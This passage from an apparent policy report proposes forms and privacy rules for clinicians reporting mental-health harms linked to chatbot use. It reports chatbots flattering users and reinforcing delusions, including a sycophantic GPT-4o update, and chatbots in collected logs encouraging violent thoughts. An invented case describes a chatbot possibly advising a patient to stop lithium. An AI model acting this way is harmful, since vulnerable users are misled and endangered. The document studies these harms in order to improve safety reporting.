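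However, a psychiatrist could meet all four conditions by signing a note that reads "Man with psychosis after heavy ChatGPT use". A reviewer could do almost nothing with this report except count it.

### What the full drug and device forms add

The full E2B format has sections for the patient's history, the event, test results, each drug and a written account of the case. The drug section has fields for the dose, the first and last dates of use, the batch number, the total dose before the first symptom, and whether the reaction came back when the patient took the drug again.

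Another field records the drug's role. A "suspect" drug may have contributed to the event, a "concomitant" drug was merely in use at the time, and "interacting" drugs may have done harm in combination. "Interacting" could suit a case like Ms A's, if her psychiatrist suspected that a stimulant and a sleepless night spent using a chatbot did more harm together than either would have alone.

Form 3500, which a US psychiatrist would use, has separate sections for drugs and devices (FDA, 2025). The device section has spaces for the model, lot and serial numbers and for the unique device identifier, a code on the label. US federal regulations require manufacturers to supply the same kinds of identifiers and to describe how the device was involved (eCFR).

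Only the drug section has boxes for whether the event eased when the patient stopped using the product and whether it returned when the patient started again. A chatbot form needs these boxes and the drug section's dates, because patients use chatbots repeatedly over weeks or months. It also needs the kind of identifying detail found in a device report, because chatbots change often.

E2B also has codes for missing information. "Asked but unknown" means somebody tried to find out and failed, while "not asked" means nobody tried. "Masked" means the sender has the information but is withholding it, for instance to protect privacy.

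A survey by the Human Line Project shows why these distinctions matter. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of its responses, 95 from people describing harm to themselves and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. A psychiatric diagnosis appeared in 55% of first-hand reports but only 9% of second-hand ones. The second-hand survey had no question about earlier diagnoses, so the combined figure of 32% is not a reliable estimate of how many of these people had been ill before.

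### The fields of a chatbot report

The table is a proposal, adapted from the drug and device forms. "Company" covers both the app's operator and the model's developer, which may be separate businesses. If they are, the operator would normally hold the account records, system prompt and stored memories, and the developer would know exactly which model it supplied.

| Field | Drug or device counterpart | What a clinician can usually learn | What only the company holds |
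|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Name, model, batch number | App or website, and any model name on the screen | Exact model version on each date; system prompt |
| Account | Operator of the device | Free, paid or work account, and who uses it | Registered age; past settings |
| Memory and custom instructions | None | Current settings, and any text the patient wrote | What the software added to each conversation |
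| Purpose | Reason for treatment | Why the patient started, and what the conversations became | Any topic labels from automated monitoring |
| Amount of use | Dose and frequency | Rough hours a day; whole nights of use | Number and times of messages |
| Dates | Start and end of treatment | First use, start of heavy use, first symptom, last use | Exact dates of use |
| Important exchanges | Product available for examination | Quotations, screenshots or an exported log | The fuller record, if the company has kept it |
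| Health | History and other medicines | Diagnosis, medication, alcohol, drugs, sleep | Only what the user typed |
| Outcome | Outcome code | Condition when last seen | Whether the patient has gone back to the app |
| Suspicion | Assessment of the link | How strong it is, and why | Its own assessment |

Most clinicians won't know the model version, so a report needs the date instead. If the company discloses when it changed its models, a reviewer can use the date, app and account type to narrow down the version. FDA's instructions for Form 3500 accept a month or just a year as the date of an event. A year is too vague for a chatbot because a version can last only days, as OpenAI's overly flattering version of GPT-4o did. A chatbot form should ask for a best estimate of the date, to within a week.

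Morrin and colleagues could date the start of the harm in only 86 of the 185 cases. Those dates cluster between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released the flattering update to ChatGPT and introduced memory across conversations. Either change might have contributed to the cluster, as might the growing number of users. The survey also opened that August, which probably favoured recent cases. The second-hand survey recorded the platform but didn't ask about the model version or memory settings, so its answers can't separate these explanations.

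Drug reporting has a useful precedent for recording changes in a chatbot's version. Form 3500 has a box for problems that follow a switch between manufacturers of the same medicine, and the FDA wants to know how the patient's response changed. A chatbot form could have a similar box for recording whether and when the patient noticed a change in the chatbot's behaviour, as Ms A did.

The account field should show whose account was used, since a teenager may be using a parent's. The report should also include any custom instructions, which are standing directions that a user writes for the chatbot. If a man has told the chatbot to speak as his spirit guide, its replies will look stranger to a reviewer who can't see that request. The clinician should ask him to copy these instructions and any saved memories he can view before he changes the settings or deletes the app.

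A patient's conversations with a chatbot can become quite different from what they first used it for. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* describes interviews with nine people who had been through "AI-induced delusional spirals". More than half had first used chatbots for practical work. A form that recorded only "work" would wrongly suggest that they were harmed by using chatbots for tasks such as drafting emails.

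Hours of use are worth recording, although they are an imperfect substitute for dose. Many phones record the time spent in each app, at least for recent weeks. When nobody has exact figures, a reasonable tick-box would be Morrin and colleagues' definition of intensive use, which is use for most waking hours, or repeated sessions that last eight hours or run overnight. Length of use needs its own question, since only 64 of their 185 reports gave it, including 5 of the 90 second-hand ones.

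The health section should include a specific question about sleep, which Form 3500 lacks. It should also list treatments for the event and their dates, separately from medicines the patient was already taking. ICH keeps these treatments out of the drug section because they can't have caused the event. But a reviewer needs the dates to judge whether a patient recovered because he stopped using the chatbot or because he started an antipsychotic.

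E2B has outcome codes for recovered, recovering, not recovered, recovered with lasting effects, fatal and unknown. These would work for chatbots if somebody updated them. Morrin and colleagues found a clear statement of recovery in 8 reports and of continuing symptoms in 30, so for most people the outcome is unclear.

Clinicians can state their suspicion as weak, moderate or strong and give a reason. E2B can hold several assessments of the same case, each with its source and method, so a report could include both a psychiatrist's "strong suspicion" and a company's "unlikely".

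### Joining the clinician's account to the company's records

Neither the clinician nor the company can complete the table alone. A conversation identifier, a code unique to each conversation in the company's records, could connect their information. The clinician would enter the code on the form, with the patient's consent, and whoever runs the reporting scheme would send it to the company. The company would look up the code and return the model version, system prompt, stored memories and any safety warnings the conversation triggered.

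The company should not be able to rewrite the clinician's account. Drug reporting rules already require each case to keep one worldwide identification number as it passes between organisations, and they forbid an organisation that forwards a case without new information from omitting or changing the medical details.

The patient could also download a copy of the conversations. The reviewer can then examine them without the company's cooperation, although the file may not include the system prompt or the exact model version. An identifier is much quicker to supply but is useless if the company has deleted the conversation. A serious case therefore justifies collecting both the copy and the identifier, and promptly asking the company to preserve its records.

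Sometimes no log is available because the patient deleted it, used the chatbot without an account, or died without leaving anyone a password. A reviewer can still learn from the dates, diagnosis and outcome, and compare the case with others. As in the bromide case, however, the reviewer won't know the chatbot's exact wording or the order in which the ideas appeared. The form should record why there is no log, since "patient refused" and "nobody asked" call for different follow-up.

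### What transcripts show, and how they can mislead

A transcript preserves the words the patient read, so the record of the exposure doesn't depend on the memory of someone who was psychotic at the time. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* calls Ms A's case unusual because her doctors could use the logs to reconstruct how her belief formed. A psychiatrist who was not involved pointed out that even this reconstruction could only establish a correlation.

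Transcripts can also be very long. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Mehta and colleagues collected logs from 19 people who said that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 20,600 messages per person. At ten seconds a message, reading a log of average length would take more than 57 hours.

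Most reports will contain excerpts of conversations, and the choice of excerpt can determine what a reviewer concludes. Moore and colleagues found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 82 in which they expressed violent thoughts about others. These were about one message in 2,600, so a random sample would probably miss them. The chatbots encouraged or facilitated the violent thoughts in a third of cases and discouraged them in a sixth. Someone could therefore make the same product look dangerous or safe by choosing different genuine excerpts.

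A log can mislead even when nobody intends it to. Some apps let users edit a message or request a new reply, and a screenshot of the final version won't show how many attempts came before it. Photographs, voice conversations and chats with other products may be missing. The text also doesn't show whether the user believed a reply, laughed at it or showed it to a friend.

Assessors may disagree even when they have the complete conversation. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a safety evaluation based on adolescent mental health conversations, three clinicians rated each conversation against the same criteria. Their agreement was only 0.55 on a measure similar to kappa, and they often differed over whether a criterion applied. A transcript gives assessors better evidence, but they still need clear instructions, and more than one person needs to read it.

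*SAFE-Teen* also has a good rule for choosing excerpts. Its automated judge must cite the messages that made a criterion relevant and the chatbot messages that determined the score. A clinician could copy the patient's message and the chatbot's reply, with the date and a few messages before and after. The form should record who chose the excerpt and whether a complete log exists. It also needs space to report omissions, such as when a patient mentioned suicide and the chatbot kept discussing something else.

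Privacy limits how widely anyone can share such a log. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), which used chatbot histories that participants donated, warns that a long history may still identify someone after researchers remove the obvious details.

According to López González, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford University plan to compare the chat logs of people with mental illness with the psychiatric history and treatment in their medical records. They want to know whether heavy chatbot use is a symptom of illness, causes it, or makes it worse. They also hope to find warning signs of a crisis that companies could use to restrict access or alert a child's parents.

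The study was due to start in 2026, and no results seem to have appeared by early December. It could fill an important gap, because Moore and colleagues had logs but relied on participants' own accounts of the harm, and the Danish and Vanderbilt researchers had clinicians' notes but no logs.

### How forms for AI incidents compare

According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an adverse event system for AI must specify which events to report, what information to include, who reports, and who receives the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) sets out seven dimensions for designing such a system.

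The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 criteria for incident reports, selected from 88 in four existing resources. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, details of the person submitting the report, supporting material, the severity, and the type of harm.

| Information | E2B(R3) drug format | OECD framework |
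|---|---|---|
| Age or sex of the person harmed | Yes; either can identify the patient | No separate field |
| Product | Name mandatory, batch number optional | Name and version optional |
| Amount and length of use | Yes | No |
| Date of the event | Yes | Optional |
| Return of symptoms on renewed use | Yes | No |
| Medical history and other drugs | Yes | No |
| Supporting material | Sender can attach documents | Mandatory |
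| Steps to reproduce the problem | No | Optional |

The OECD framework has to cover harms as different as a biased hiring tool and a car crash, so it unsurprisingly lacks clinical fields. It drew on four resources, none of them a medical reporting system: a scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, a portal for product recalls, and a monitor that finds incidents in the news.

Applying the rule on supporting material strictly could cause problems in a chatbot scheme, because a clinician may have no transcript. The field accepts plain text, though, so a short explanation might be enough. The optional product name is a bigger problem, because a report that doesn't name the chatbot can't contribute to a warning about it. Perset and colleagues expect others to adapt the framework and make more fields mandatory, and a chatbot scheme should make the product name mandatory.

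People who test software also file flaw reports, which describe a fault whether or not it has harmed anyone. The most useful part is usually the steps for reproducing the fault. A clinician can seldom provide these, because the patient's saved memories and earlier messages shaped the chatbot's reply. The company could use the clinician's case to reproduce the fault and then write its own flaw report. The two reports should share a case number but remain separate, because the patient may have received a reply that the company can't reproduce.

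### One case, written twice

The invented patient with the secret mission shows how much the details matter. A tired psychiatrist might send this:

> Man with psychosis after weeks of heavy use of Chatbot X.
> ?AI psychosis. Now on ward.

With some help from the patient's wife, the same psychiatrist could send this:

> A 34-year-old man with bipolar disorder had one manic episode in 2019 and then stayed well on lithium. In January 2026 he began using Chatbot X for work emails (phone app, own paid account, memory on, no custom instructions). From about April 27, he talked to it for 4 to 6 hours most nights, by his wife's estimate. She noticed him sleeping about 3 hours a night from May 4, and he first mentioned a secret mission around May 10. He stopped lithium around May 20. He says the chatbot advised this, but the reporter has not seen that exchange. The reporter has seen one from May 9,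 in which he asked if repeated number plates could be a message and the chatbot replied that only he could see the pattern. He has been in hospital with grandiose delusions since June 1. He restarted lithium and began olanzapine, an antipsychotic, that day, and has not used the chatbot since. His drug screen was negative, and no alcohol was involved. The delusions were fading by June 15. He has exported the full log and agreed to share it. The reporter strongly suspects that the chatbot reinforced the delusion, though the mania may have started first.

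Both versions meet the four minimum conditions, but they are far from equally useful.

| What a reviewer wants to do | Two-line note | Fuller report |
|---|---|---|
| Count the case | Yes | Yes |
| Classify it as serious | Probably, from "on ward" | Yes, hospital admission |
| Recognise a duplicate report | No | Probably, from age, sex and dates |
| Compare heavy use with the first symptom | No | Yes, with approximate dates |
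| Consider other causes | No | Yes: bipolar disorder, lost sleep, stopped lithium |
| Judge the effect of stopping the chatbot | No | Very little, as treatment began the same day |
| Identify the model version | No | Yes, if the company checks its records for those dates |
| Check what the chatbot wrote | No | Yes, from the log |

Heavy use began a week before his wife noticed the lost sleep, but an early manic episode could have caused both, so the fuller report doesn't prove that the chatbot contributed. It does let the reviewer examine the messages from late April for signs that he was already unwell.

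The reviewer can also search the log for "lithium". If the chatbot did advise the patient to stop taking it, that may be the most urgent finding in the case, because other patients could receive the same advice. A reviewer who had only the two-line note would have no reason to search for it. The fuller version fits well within the 4,000 characters that Form 3500 allows for describing an event.

### A short core with follow-up questions

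It is hard to get a busy clinician to write the fuller version. FDA estimates that Form 3500 takes an average of 40 minutes per report, including the time to find the information. Lack of time is one of the main reasons clinicians give for not reporting, and a form for chatbot harms with every field in the table could take longer. But the Human Line Project's survey shows that essential facts go missing when a form doesn't ask for them.

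FDA's advice to reporters is to send the report even without all the details and to fill in only the relevant sections. A chatbot scheme could go further and put a short core on one screen:

1. The patient's age and sex, and a code that lets the clinician find the record again.
2. What happened, and when the first symptom appeared.
3. The outcome so far, with tick-boxes for death, danger to life, hospital admission and lasting disability.
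4. Which chatbot, and whether the patient used an app, a website or another product.
5. When heavy use began, and when it stopped.
6. What the chatbot wrote or failed to do, and whether the clinician saw this or heard about it.
7. Other possible causes, with tick-boxes for earlier illness, lost sleep, alcohol or drugs, and changes in medication.
8. Whether a log or conversation identifier exists, and who has it.
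9. How strongly the clinician suspects the chatbot, and how to contact the clinician.

Only the four minimum elements would be compulsory. Every other item would allow the answers "asked but unknown" and "not asked", so a clinician could finish the form without guessing. Reports of near misses would use the same core and describe the harm the patient escaped.

The remaining questions could come later and depend on the case. For psychosis, they would cover sleep, treatment dates and which ideas the patient had before the chatbot mentioned them. For a poisoning, they would cover the substance, the amount and the source of the instructions, and for delayed care, when the chatbot gave its advice and when the patient reached a doctor. A patient or relative may be better able than the clinician to report hours of use and account settings. The company would receive only the technical questions.

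Some clinicians would never answer the follow-up questions, but the scheme could still collect more information. If a shorter form doubled the number of reports and half of the reporters answered the later questions, reviewers would have as many full reports as before, plus an equal number of short ones. Whether a short form would have this effect for chatbot harms is unknown. A few clinics could find out by randomly assigning clinicians to the short or the long form and comparing how many usable reports each produced.

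## Patient confidentiality when a report leaves the clinic

A clinician who files even a short report shares details of a patient's illness with someone outside the clinic. US privacy law lets clinicians report harm from a drug without the patient's permission. Without that permission, they can probably still report harm linked to a general-purpose chatbot to a public health agency, but they probably can't send the company that runs the chatbot a report that could identify the patient.

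### What US privacy law permits

The privacy rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, binds most doctors, therapists and hospitals. They generally need a patient's signed authorisation to disclose identifiable health information for purposes other than treatment, payment and running the clinic. eCFR's *§ 164.512 Uses and disclosures* lists exceptions, including two that allow clinicians to report adverse drug events.

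One exception covers disclosures to public health authorities that are "authorized by law to collect or receive such information" to prevent or control disease, injury or disability. According to HHS, the US health department, these include the FDA, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and state and local health departments. A private body also qualifies if it works under contract with such an agency.

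The other exception lets a clinician report to "a person subject to the jurisdiction" of the FDA, usually a manufacturer, about "an FDA-regulated product or activity for which that person has responsibility". The permitted purposes include reporting adverse events and problems with a product's use or labelling.

Under both exceptions, the clinician should disclose only the minimum necessary information. According to HHS, a suspected link between the AI and the harm is enough here too. Clinicians may also rely on a health authority's statement of what it needs, so if an agency published a standard form, that form would largely determine how much information they could send.

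Suppose the psychiatrist wants to report the case of the patient with the secret mission, who used a general-purpose chatbot. The company exception does not apply because the FDA does not regulate the chatbot. It would not apply even if the same developer also sold an approved medical app, since the exception covers only the regulated product.

The exception for health authorities doesn't mention products, so a state health department with a broad mandate to prevent injury could probably receive the report. It is less certain that the FDA could, because although it is a public health authority, its power to collect reports comes mainly from laws about the products it regulates. A cautious hospital lawyer would want the agency to confirm in writing that it may collect reports about chatbots it doesn't regulate.

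HIPAA also lets a clinician warn someone who can reasonably prevent a serious and imminent threat. That person could be the developer of a chatbot that is helping a patient plan an attack. Researchers can search identifiable records if a review board waives the need for authorisation. If a state required clinicians to report chatbot harms, HIPAA would permit those reports because it allows disclosures required by law.

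### The remaining routes

| Route | Patient's authorisation | Possible recipient | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health report | Not needed | Agency with legal power to collect it | No agency has an established channel |
| Signed authorisation | Needed | Anyone it names, including the developer | The patient may be too ill to decide |
| De-identified report | Not needed | Anyone | Transcripts are hard to de-identify |
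| Limited data set | Not needed | Recipient who signs a data use agreement for research or public health | Names, account numbers and web links must go, though dates can stay |
| Report by the patient or family | Not applicable | Anyone | Clinical details are often missing |

An authorisation is the simplest way to send a developer the transcript and the conversation identifier. It must specify the information, the recipient and the purpose. A patient who thinks the chatbot is giving him secret orders may not be able to weigh this decision, so the clinician should usually wait until he has improved. A parent can usually sign for a child, and an executor can sign for a patient who has died. HIPAA protects a dead patient's information for 50 years (eCFR), so a psychiatrist can't simply send a developer the clinic's copy of a chat log after a suicide.

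HIPAA doesn't stop patients or relatives from sending their own copy of the conversation log, so they could report the same evening and attach the whole log. But relatives may not know the diagnosis or treatment dates, so a clinician could help the patient complete the form or provide a discharge summary for the patient to attach.

### Psychotherapy notes and addiction records

HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, which a therapist writes about a counselling session and keeps apart from the main record. *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization is required* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) sets a separate authorisation rule for these notes, with no exception for ordinary public health reports. A therapist can still report the diagnosis, symptoms and treatment dates from the main record. A chat log the patient brings in is probably not a psychotherapy note, because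 it records a conversation with software and contains none of the therapist's analysis.

Federally assisted addiction programmes must follow a separate set of rules, known as Part 2. Under *Disclosures for public health* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), they can send records to a public health authority without patient consent, but only after de-identifying them. *Change to 42 CFR Part 2 Permits Sharing Deidentified SUD Records* (Leloudis, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes this provision as new. Programmes had until February 16, 2026 to comply with the revised rules. If a patient who used stimulants and a chatbot was treated at both a psychiatric ward and an addiction clinic, the ward could give a state health department his exact admission date, but the clinic would normally have to remove dates from its report.

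### The position in Britain and the European Union

British doctors have a common-law duty of confidence and must also follow data protection law. The Yellow Card scheme reduces the confidentiality problem by asking for details such as age and sex instead of the patient's full name. Under both the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British version, using health data requires a special justification. One possible ground is the public interest in public health, such as the safety of medicines and medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot is usually neither, though the wording could allow a national law to cover it. Replacing a name with a code doesn't by itself exempt a report from these rules, because someone may still be able to link it to the patient.

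### A message with no name in it

HIPAA no longer applies to patient information once a clinician has properly de-identified it. Foley & Lardner's *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI* describes two methods. In the first, a qualified expert determines that the risk of identifying the patient is very small. In the second, called "safe harbor", the clinician removes 18 kinds of identifier and must not actually know that the remaining information could identify the patient.

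Safe harbor requires removing everything but the year from a patient's dates, which would spoil many chatbot reports because reviewers need the date to work out the model version. The clinician could keep intervals, such as "first symptom 13 days after heavy use began". Naming the version instead might not be safe, since a version that was available for only four days almost reveals the date. The clinician would also have to remove the conversation identifier.

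Transcripts are harder still. Suppose a patient typed this invented message to a chatbot:

> I stopped the ferry halfway again this morning because the bell told me to. The harbour office took my keys and there's a bit about it in the paper. My sister plays the organ at church so the whole island will know by Sunday. You said the bell was meant for me. What does it want now?

Software that looks for names, addresses and phone numbers would find nothing to remove from the message. But a small island has few ferry skippers, and probably only one whose story was in the paper. A neighbour would know who it was, and a stranger could find out by searching for the article. Mondaq's *OCR Issues Guidance on Methods for De-Identification of PHI* lists details that HHS warns may identify someone, including three that appear in the message: a well-publicised event, a revealing occupation and a clear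 family relationship.

An editor could change it to "I stopped work because a sound told me to" and delete the newspaper and the sister. The most important line, in which the patient recalls the chatbot endorsing his belief, could stay almost intact. But the reviewer would no longer know that the patient was in charge of a boat full of passengers, which affects how dangerous the reply was. Carefully editing an average log from Moore and colleagues' study would also take 343 hours, at one minute per message.

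Software can do some of this work, but results vary greatly. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a comparison on nursing notes in which one trained model found 39% of the names and dictionary-based tools found 97%. In a log with 500 mentions of names, a tool that finds 97% would still miss 15.

Removing every name from a report may not be enough to hide the patient's identity. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested this with 822 synthetic interviews based on real people, and the strongest AI set-ups identified 47% to 48% of them. The researchers then masked names and other named entities in a sample of interviews that the models could already identify, and at least one model still identified 85.3%. These people had public profiles, so they were easier to find than most patients. Among 1,250 real anonymised interviews, the researchers verified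 43 matches, or 3.4%. The rate for psychiatric patients could be higher or lower. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI agents could do identification work that would take a person hours.

Changing details of a patient's story protects the patient better than masking names. In *Anonpsy*, Lim and Kim (2026) broke psychiatric cases into symptoms, treatments and events, altered the identifying circumstances, and had a language model rewrite each case. Five psychiatrists rated the risk of identification from 1 to 5. The average was 1.54 for these versions and 2.80 for versions the same model rewrote without the structured method. The psychiatrists' diagnoses were about as accurate as with the originals. However, two of the psychiatrists thought one case was still recognisable because of a rare diagnosis, Lyme disease.

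Lim and Kim used polished teaching cases, which are much tidier than chat logs. Their method also deliberately changes patients' circumstances and thoughts. These changes may preserve a diagnosis, but a reviewer needs the original words, in their original order, to tell whether a chatbot introduced an idea. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) warns that faulty de-identification can change clinically relevant facts. A rewritten transcript should therefore be clearly labelled as rewritten, and the reporting scheme should keep the original under restricted access if the law allows.

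De-identification is least effective when the report goes to the developer, which may still have the conversation. Its staff could search for one exact sentence quoted in the report, find the account, and learn that the user had been in hospital with psychosis. A clinician who knows this is possible could hardly rely on safe harbor to send verbatim quotations.

Paraphrasing a conversation would stop an exact-text search from finding it, but the developer might still recognise the user. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, matched anonymised conversations to users' earlier ones. They correctly linked at least one conversation for up to about 10% of users in a general chat dataset and 50–75% in a small coding dataset, while wrongly matching no more than 10% of users who weren't in the records. Rewriting the text made little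 difference. If the developer needs the actual exchange, asking the patient for permission to share it is safer than treating the excerpt as anonymous.

### Consent to investigate, test and train

A patient may want the company to find out what went wrong without wanting it to train a model on his breakdown. In its *Comments on Docket No. FDA–2025–N–2338* (October 2025), the American Psychiatric Association asked the FDA for a ban on retraining with patient data "without explicit, informed consent". It also asked for common standards for assessing the risk that someone could identify patients in mental health datasets. The letter concerned mental health devices, but the case for consent is at least as strong for a general-purpose chatbot, because its users may not expect their conversations to become clinical evidence.

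Developers have good reason to want the raw conversation, because they shape a model's behaviour during post-training with examples, ratings and rewards. The messages that led to a bad reply are much more useful for this than a summary such as "the chatbot encouraged a delusion". Many companies already train on users' conversations. The clinician's report adds that a particular conversation preceded a hospital admission, which is valuable to the developer and probably what the patient most wants to keep private.

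Developers may not always need identifiable text. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) describes research in which models trained on de-identified clinical text performed about as well as models trained on the originals. The models were tested on language-processing tasks, so the result may not hold for teaching a chatbot when to stop agreeing with someone. The survey also found that realistic synthetic notes can carry privacy risks similar to those of real ones.

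Separate permissions would let the patient agree to one use and refuse another.

| Permission | What the company may do | If the patient withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Find the conversation and examine the records behind it | Stop work and delete the case file, unless the law requires the company to keep it |
| Testing | Keep the exchange and try it on later models | Delete the test, although earlier results remain |
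| Training | Use the exchange to change a model's behaviour | Leave it out of future training, but its effect on a finished model may be impossible to remove |

The consent form should state plainly that patients can revoke a HIPAA authorisation in writing, except where the clinic has already acted on it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). HIPAA generally doesn't bind a chatbot developer that receives a report, so the developer would have to make its own enforceable promise to stop using the data.

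Separating consents has a precedent in the addiction rules, under which HHS requires separate consent for counselling notes and forbids combining consent for legal proceedings with consent for anything else. Separation could also increase reporting. If, hypothetically, 80 of 100 patients would allow an investigation but only 40 would also allow training, a single all-or-nothing form would produce 40 reports instead of 80. Nobody seems to have asked such patients what they would accept.

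The main objection is that a patient who has just left a psychiatric ward may not want to read three consent forms. The clinician could ask only about the investigation at first and raise testing and training after the patient recovers. The patient also can't consent for other people in the log, so the company should remove the ferry skipper's sister from any test or training example.

### Whether lawyers can obtain a report

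If the patient sues the developer, either side may want the clinician's report. HIPAA lets a clinic disclose what a court order expressly covers. Without a court order, the clinic can still answer a lawyer's subpoena if it receives adequate assurance that the lawyer has tried to notify the patient or sought a protective order. A protective order forbids the parties from using the records outside the case and requires them to return or destroy the records when the case ends.

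US courts also recognise a privilege, or right to withhold evidence, for confidential conversations between patients and psychotherapists. A patient who sues over psychological harm may lose some of that protection. Conversations with chatbots have no established equivalent. Pham and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that in a lawsuit "we could be required to produce" sensitive chats.

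In 1995, FDA wrote that the success of MedWatch, its adverse event reporting program, depended largely on voluntary reports from health professionals. FDA rules forbid drug and device companies from revealing the identity of a voluntary reporter or patient, with narrow exceptions that include a malpractice case between the reporter and the patient. These rules would not apply to a developer that received a report about an unregulated chatbot.

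Stronger protection may be available for reports to patient safety organisations, which are federally listed bodies that collect and analyse reports from health professionals. HIPAA treats their work as part of the clinic's own operations, so a clinician can usually send them identifiable information without the patient's authorisation. 42 U.S.C. § 299b–22 protects material that a clinician prepares for and reports to such an organisation. Lawyers generally can't subpoena this material or use it as evidence, and an employer can't punish someone for reporting in good faith.

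The privilege doesn't cover the medical record or anything else that exists separately. A psychiatrist's analysis of how the ward missed a patient's chatbot use could be privileged, but the court could still obtain the patient's chart and chat log. The privilege also has an exception for some criminal cases.

Courts have disagreed about how far the privilege extends. A federal appeals court, in *In re BayCare Medical Group*, sided with a health system that a lower court had ordered to hand over quality files in a discrimination case. Faben, Melamed and Stoltzfus Nankerville (2024) argue in *An Uncertain Privilege Is No Privilege At All* that courts and litigants misunderstand the law. Clinicians therefore shouldn't assume that a report will stay secret just because it went to one of these organisations.

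The privilege also makes it harder to inform the developer. eCFR lets clinicians share protected material with companies that must report to the FDA about a regulated product, which doesn't help if the chatbot is unregulated. The organisation could release a version that identifies neither the patient nor the clinicians, but that version would lose the privilege. Or every clinician named in the report could authorise its release in writing. The rule's wording suggests that the report would then stay privileged after the developer receives it, though the patient would still have to authorise the release of identifiable health information.

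Clinicians should keep facts and judgements separate. A report to a health agency should contain the dates, symptoms, quotations and grounds for suspicion, and the clinician should assume that a court may see it. Any review of mistakes in the patient's care belongs in the patient safety system.

Developers have a different worry, because each report is evidence that they knew about a possible danger. That might tempt them to avoid collecting reports, even though their chat logs could still show what happened. Congress could give developers a similar privilege for their internal safety analyses. But injured patients might then lose access to evidence that a company had ignored warnings, so any such law should keep the original reports, chat logs and dates of receipt available to the courts.

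## Who should receive the reports

A clinician could send a report about a chatbot to a regulator, the company behind the chatbot, or an independent body. Each could do something useful with it that the others can't, so the best arrangement is probably a single form sent to all three.

| | Regulator | Developer | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Can force changes, but only to products the law covers | Can change its own model within days | None, though it can publish warnings |
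| Access to conversations | Can demand records from companies it regulates | Has them already, unless someone deleted them | Sees what patients or companies choose to share |
| Independence | Independent of the company, though not of politics | Low, because a report may be evidence against it | High, if the companies don't fund it |
| Trust among clinicians | Familiar from drug reporting | Probably low | Probably high among those who know it |

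The last row is partly guesswork, and the Woodnewton interviews suggest that clinicians who know about a scheme may still not think to use it for software.

### How intended purpose decides what a regulator covers

Whether a product is a medical device depends largely on its intended purpose, which is what its maker says it is for. US law defines a device as an article intended for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Suppose two companies sell apps that run on the same model and give a sad user the same advice. If one company advertises its app as a treatment for depression, the app is a device and the company must report deaths and serious injuries. If the other advertises its app as "a friend who always listens", it probably has no such duty.

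Some low-risk software falls into a middle category, where the FDA could apply its device rules but chooses not to. The agency's Gioia Guerrieri explained this policy, called "enforcement discretion", at an FDA meeting in November 2025.

Companies can take advantage of these distinctions. A group of scholars writing through Stanford HAI (2025), an AI research institute, told the FDA that companies avoid regulation by calling their chatbots "wellness" products or adding a disclaimer. The group also described an especially hard case, in which someone instructs a general-purpose model to play a therapist. Users have sent hundreds of thousands of messages to such characters. They are hard to classify because the person who wrote the character plainly intended it to act as a therapist, even though the model's developer may not have.

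### The November 2025 advisory committee meeting

Guerrieri spoke at the second meeting of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. The meeting covered generative AI devices for mental health. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, began by explaining that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools. That left out ChatGPT, the product in most of the detailed cases psychiatrists have published.

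The products within the committee's scope didn't yet exist. The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but none used generative AI for a mental health condition. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page from a company that makes a mental health app, reports that the total had reached 1,614 by September 2026, still with no such product.

The FDA asked an expert panel about a hypothetical chatbot that treats major depression. *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) describes how the panel's worries grew as the agency varied the scenario. For a prescription version for adults, the panel wanted a clinician to keep some oversight. The psychiatrist Wayne Goodman said an over-the-counter version would make him "very nervous". When the agency extended the idea to children, Bhatt said the panel was "so concerned that we don't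 know what to say".

Goodman also wanted regular feedback on any patient he prescribed the chatbot to, as he would expect from a therapist. The prescribing doctor has a reason to watch for harm and report it. Nobody prescribes a general-purpose chatbot, so no particular doctor has that responsibility.

Several members of the public tried to widen the discussion. William Agnew and Desmond Ong, who study language models, presented evidence that general-purpose models can reinforce delusions and assist self-harm. Sneha Dave, who runs a charity for young people with chronic illness, asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as devices. Rebecca Haigler and Morgan Bailie, from the consultancy Healthsperien, called for a national registry to monitor the safety of generative AI mental health tools. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a support app called Ash, however, argued that existing FDA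 rules already deal with the main risks of wellness products.

Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen warned that once the FDA has authorised an autonomous product, its maker may use that authorisation as a defence when injured users sue. Bringing chatbots under the FDA could therefore improve reporting but make it harder for those users to win compensation.

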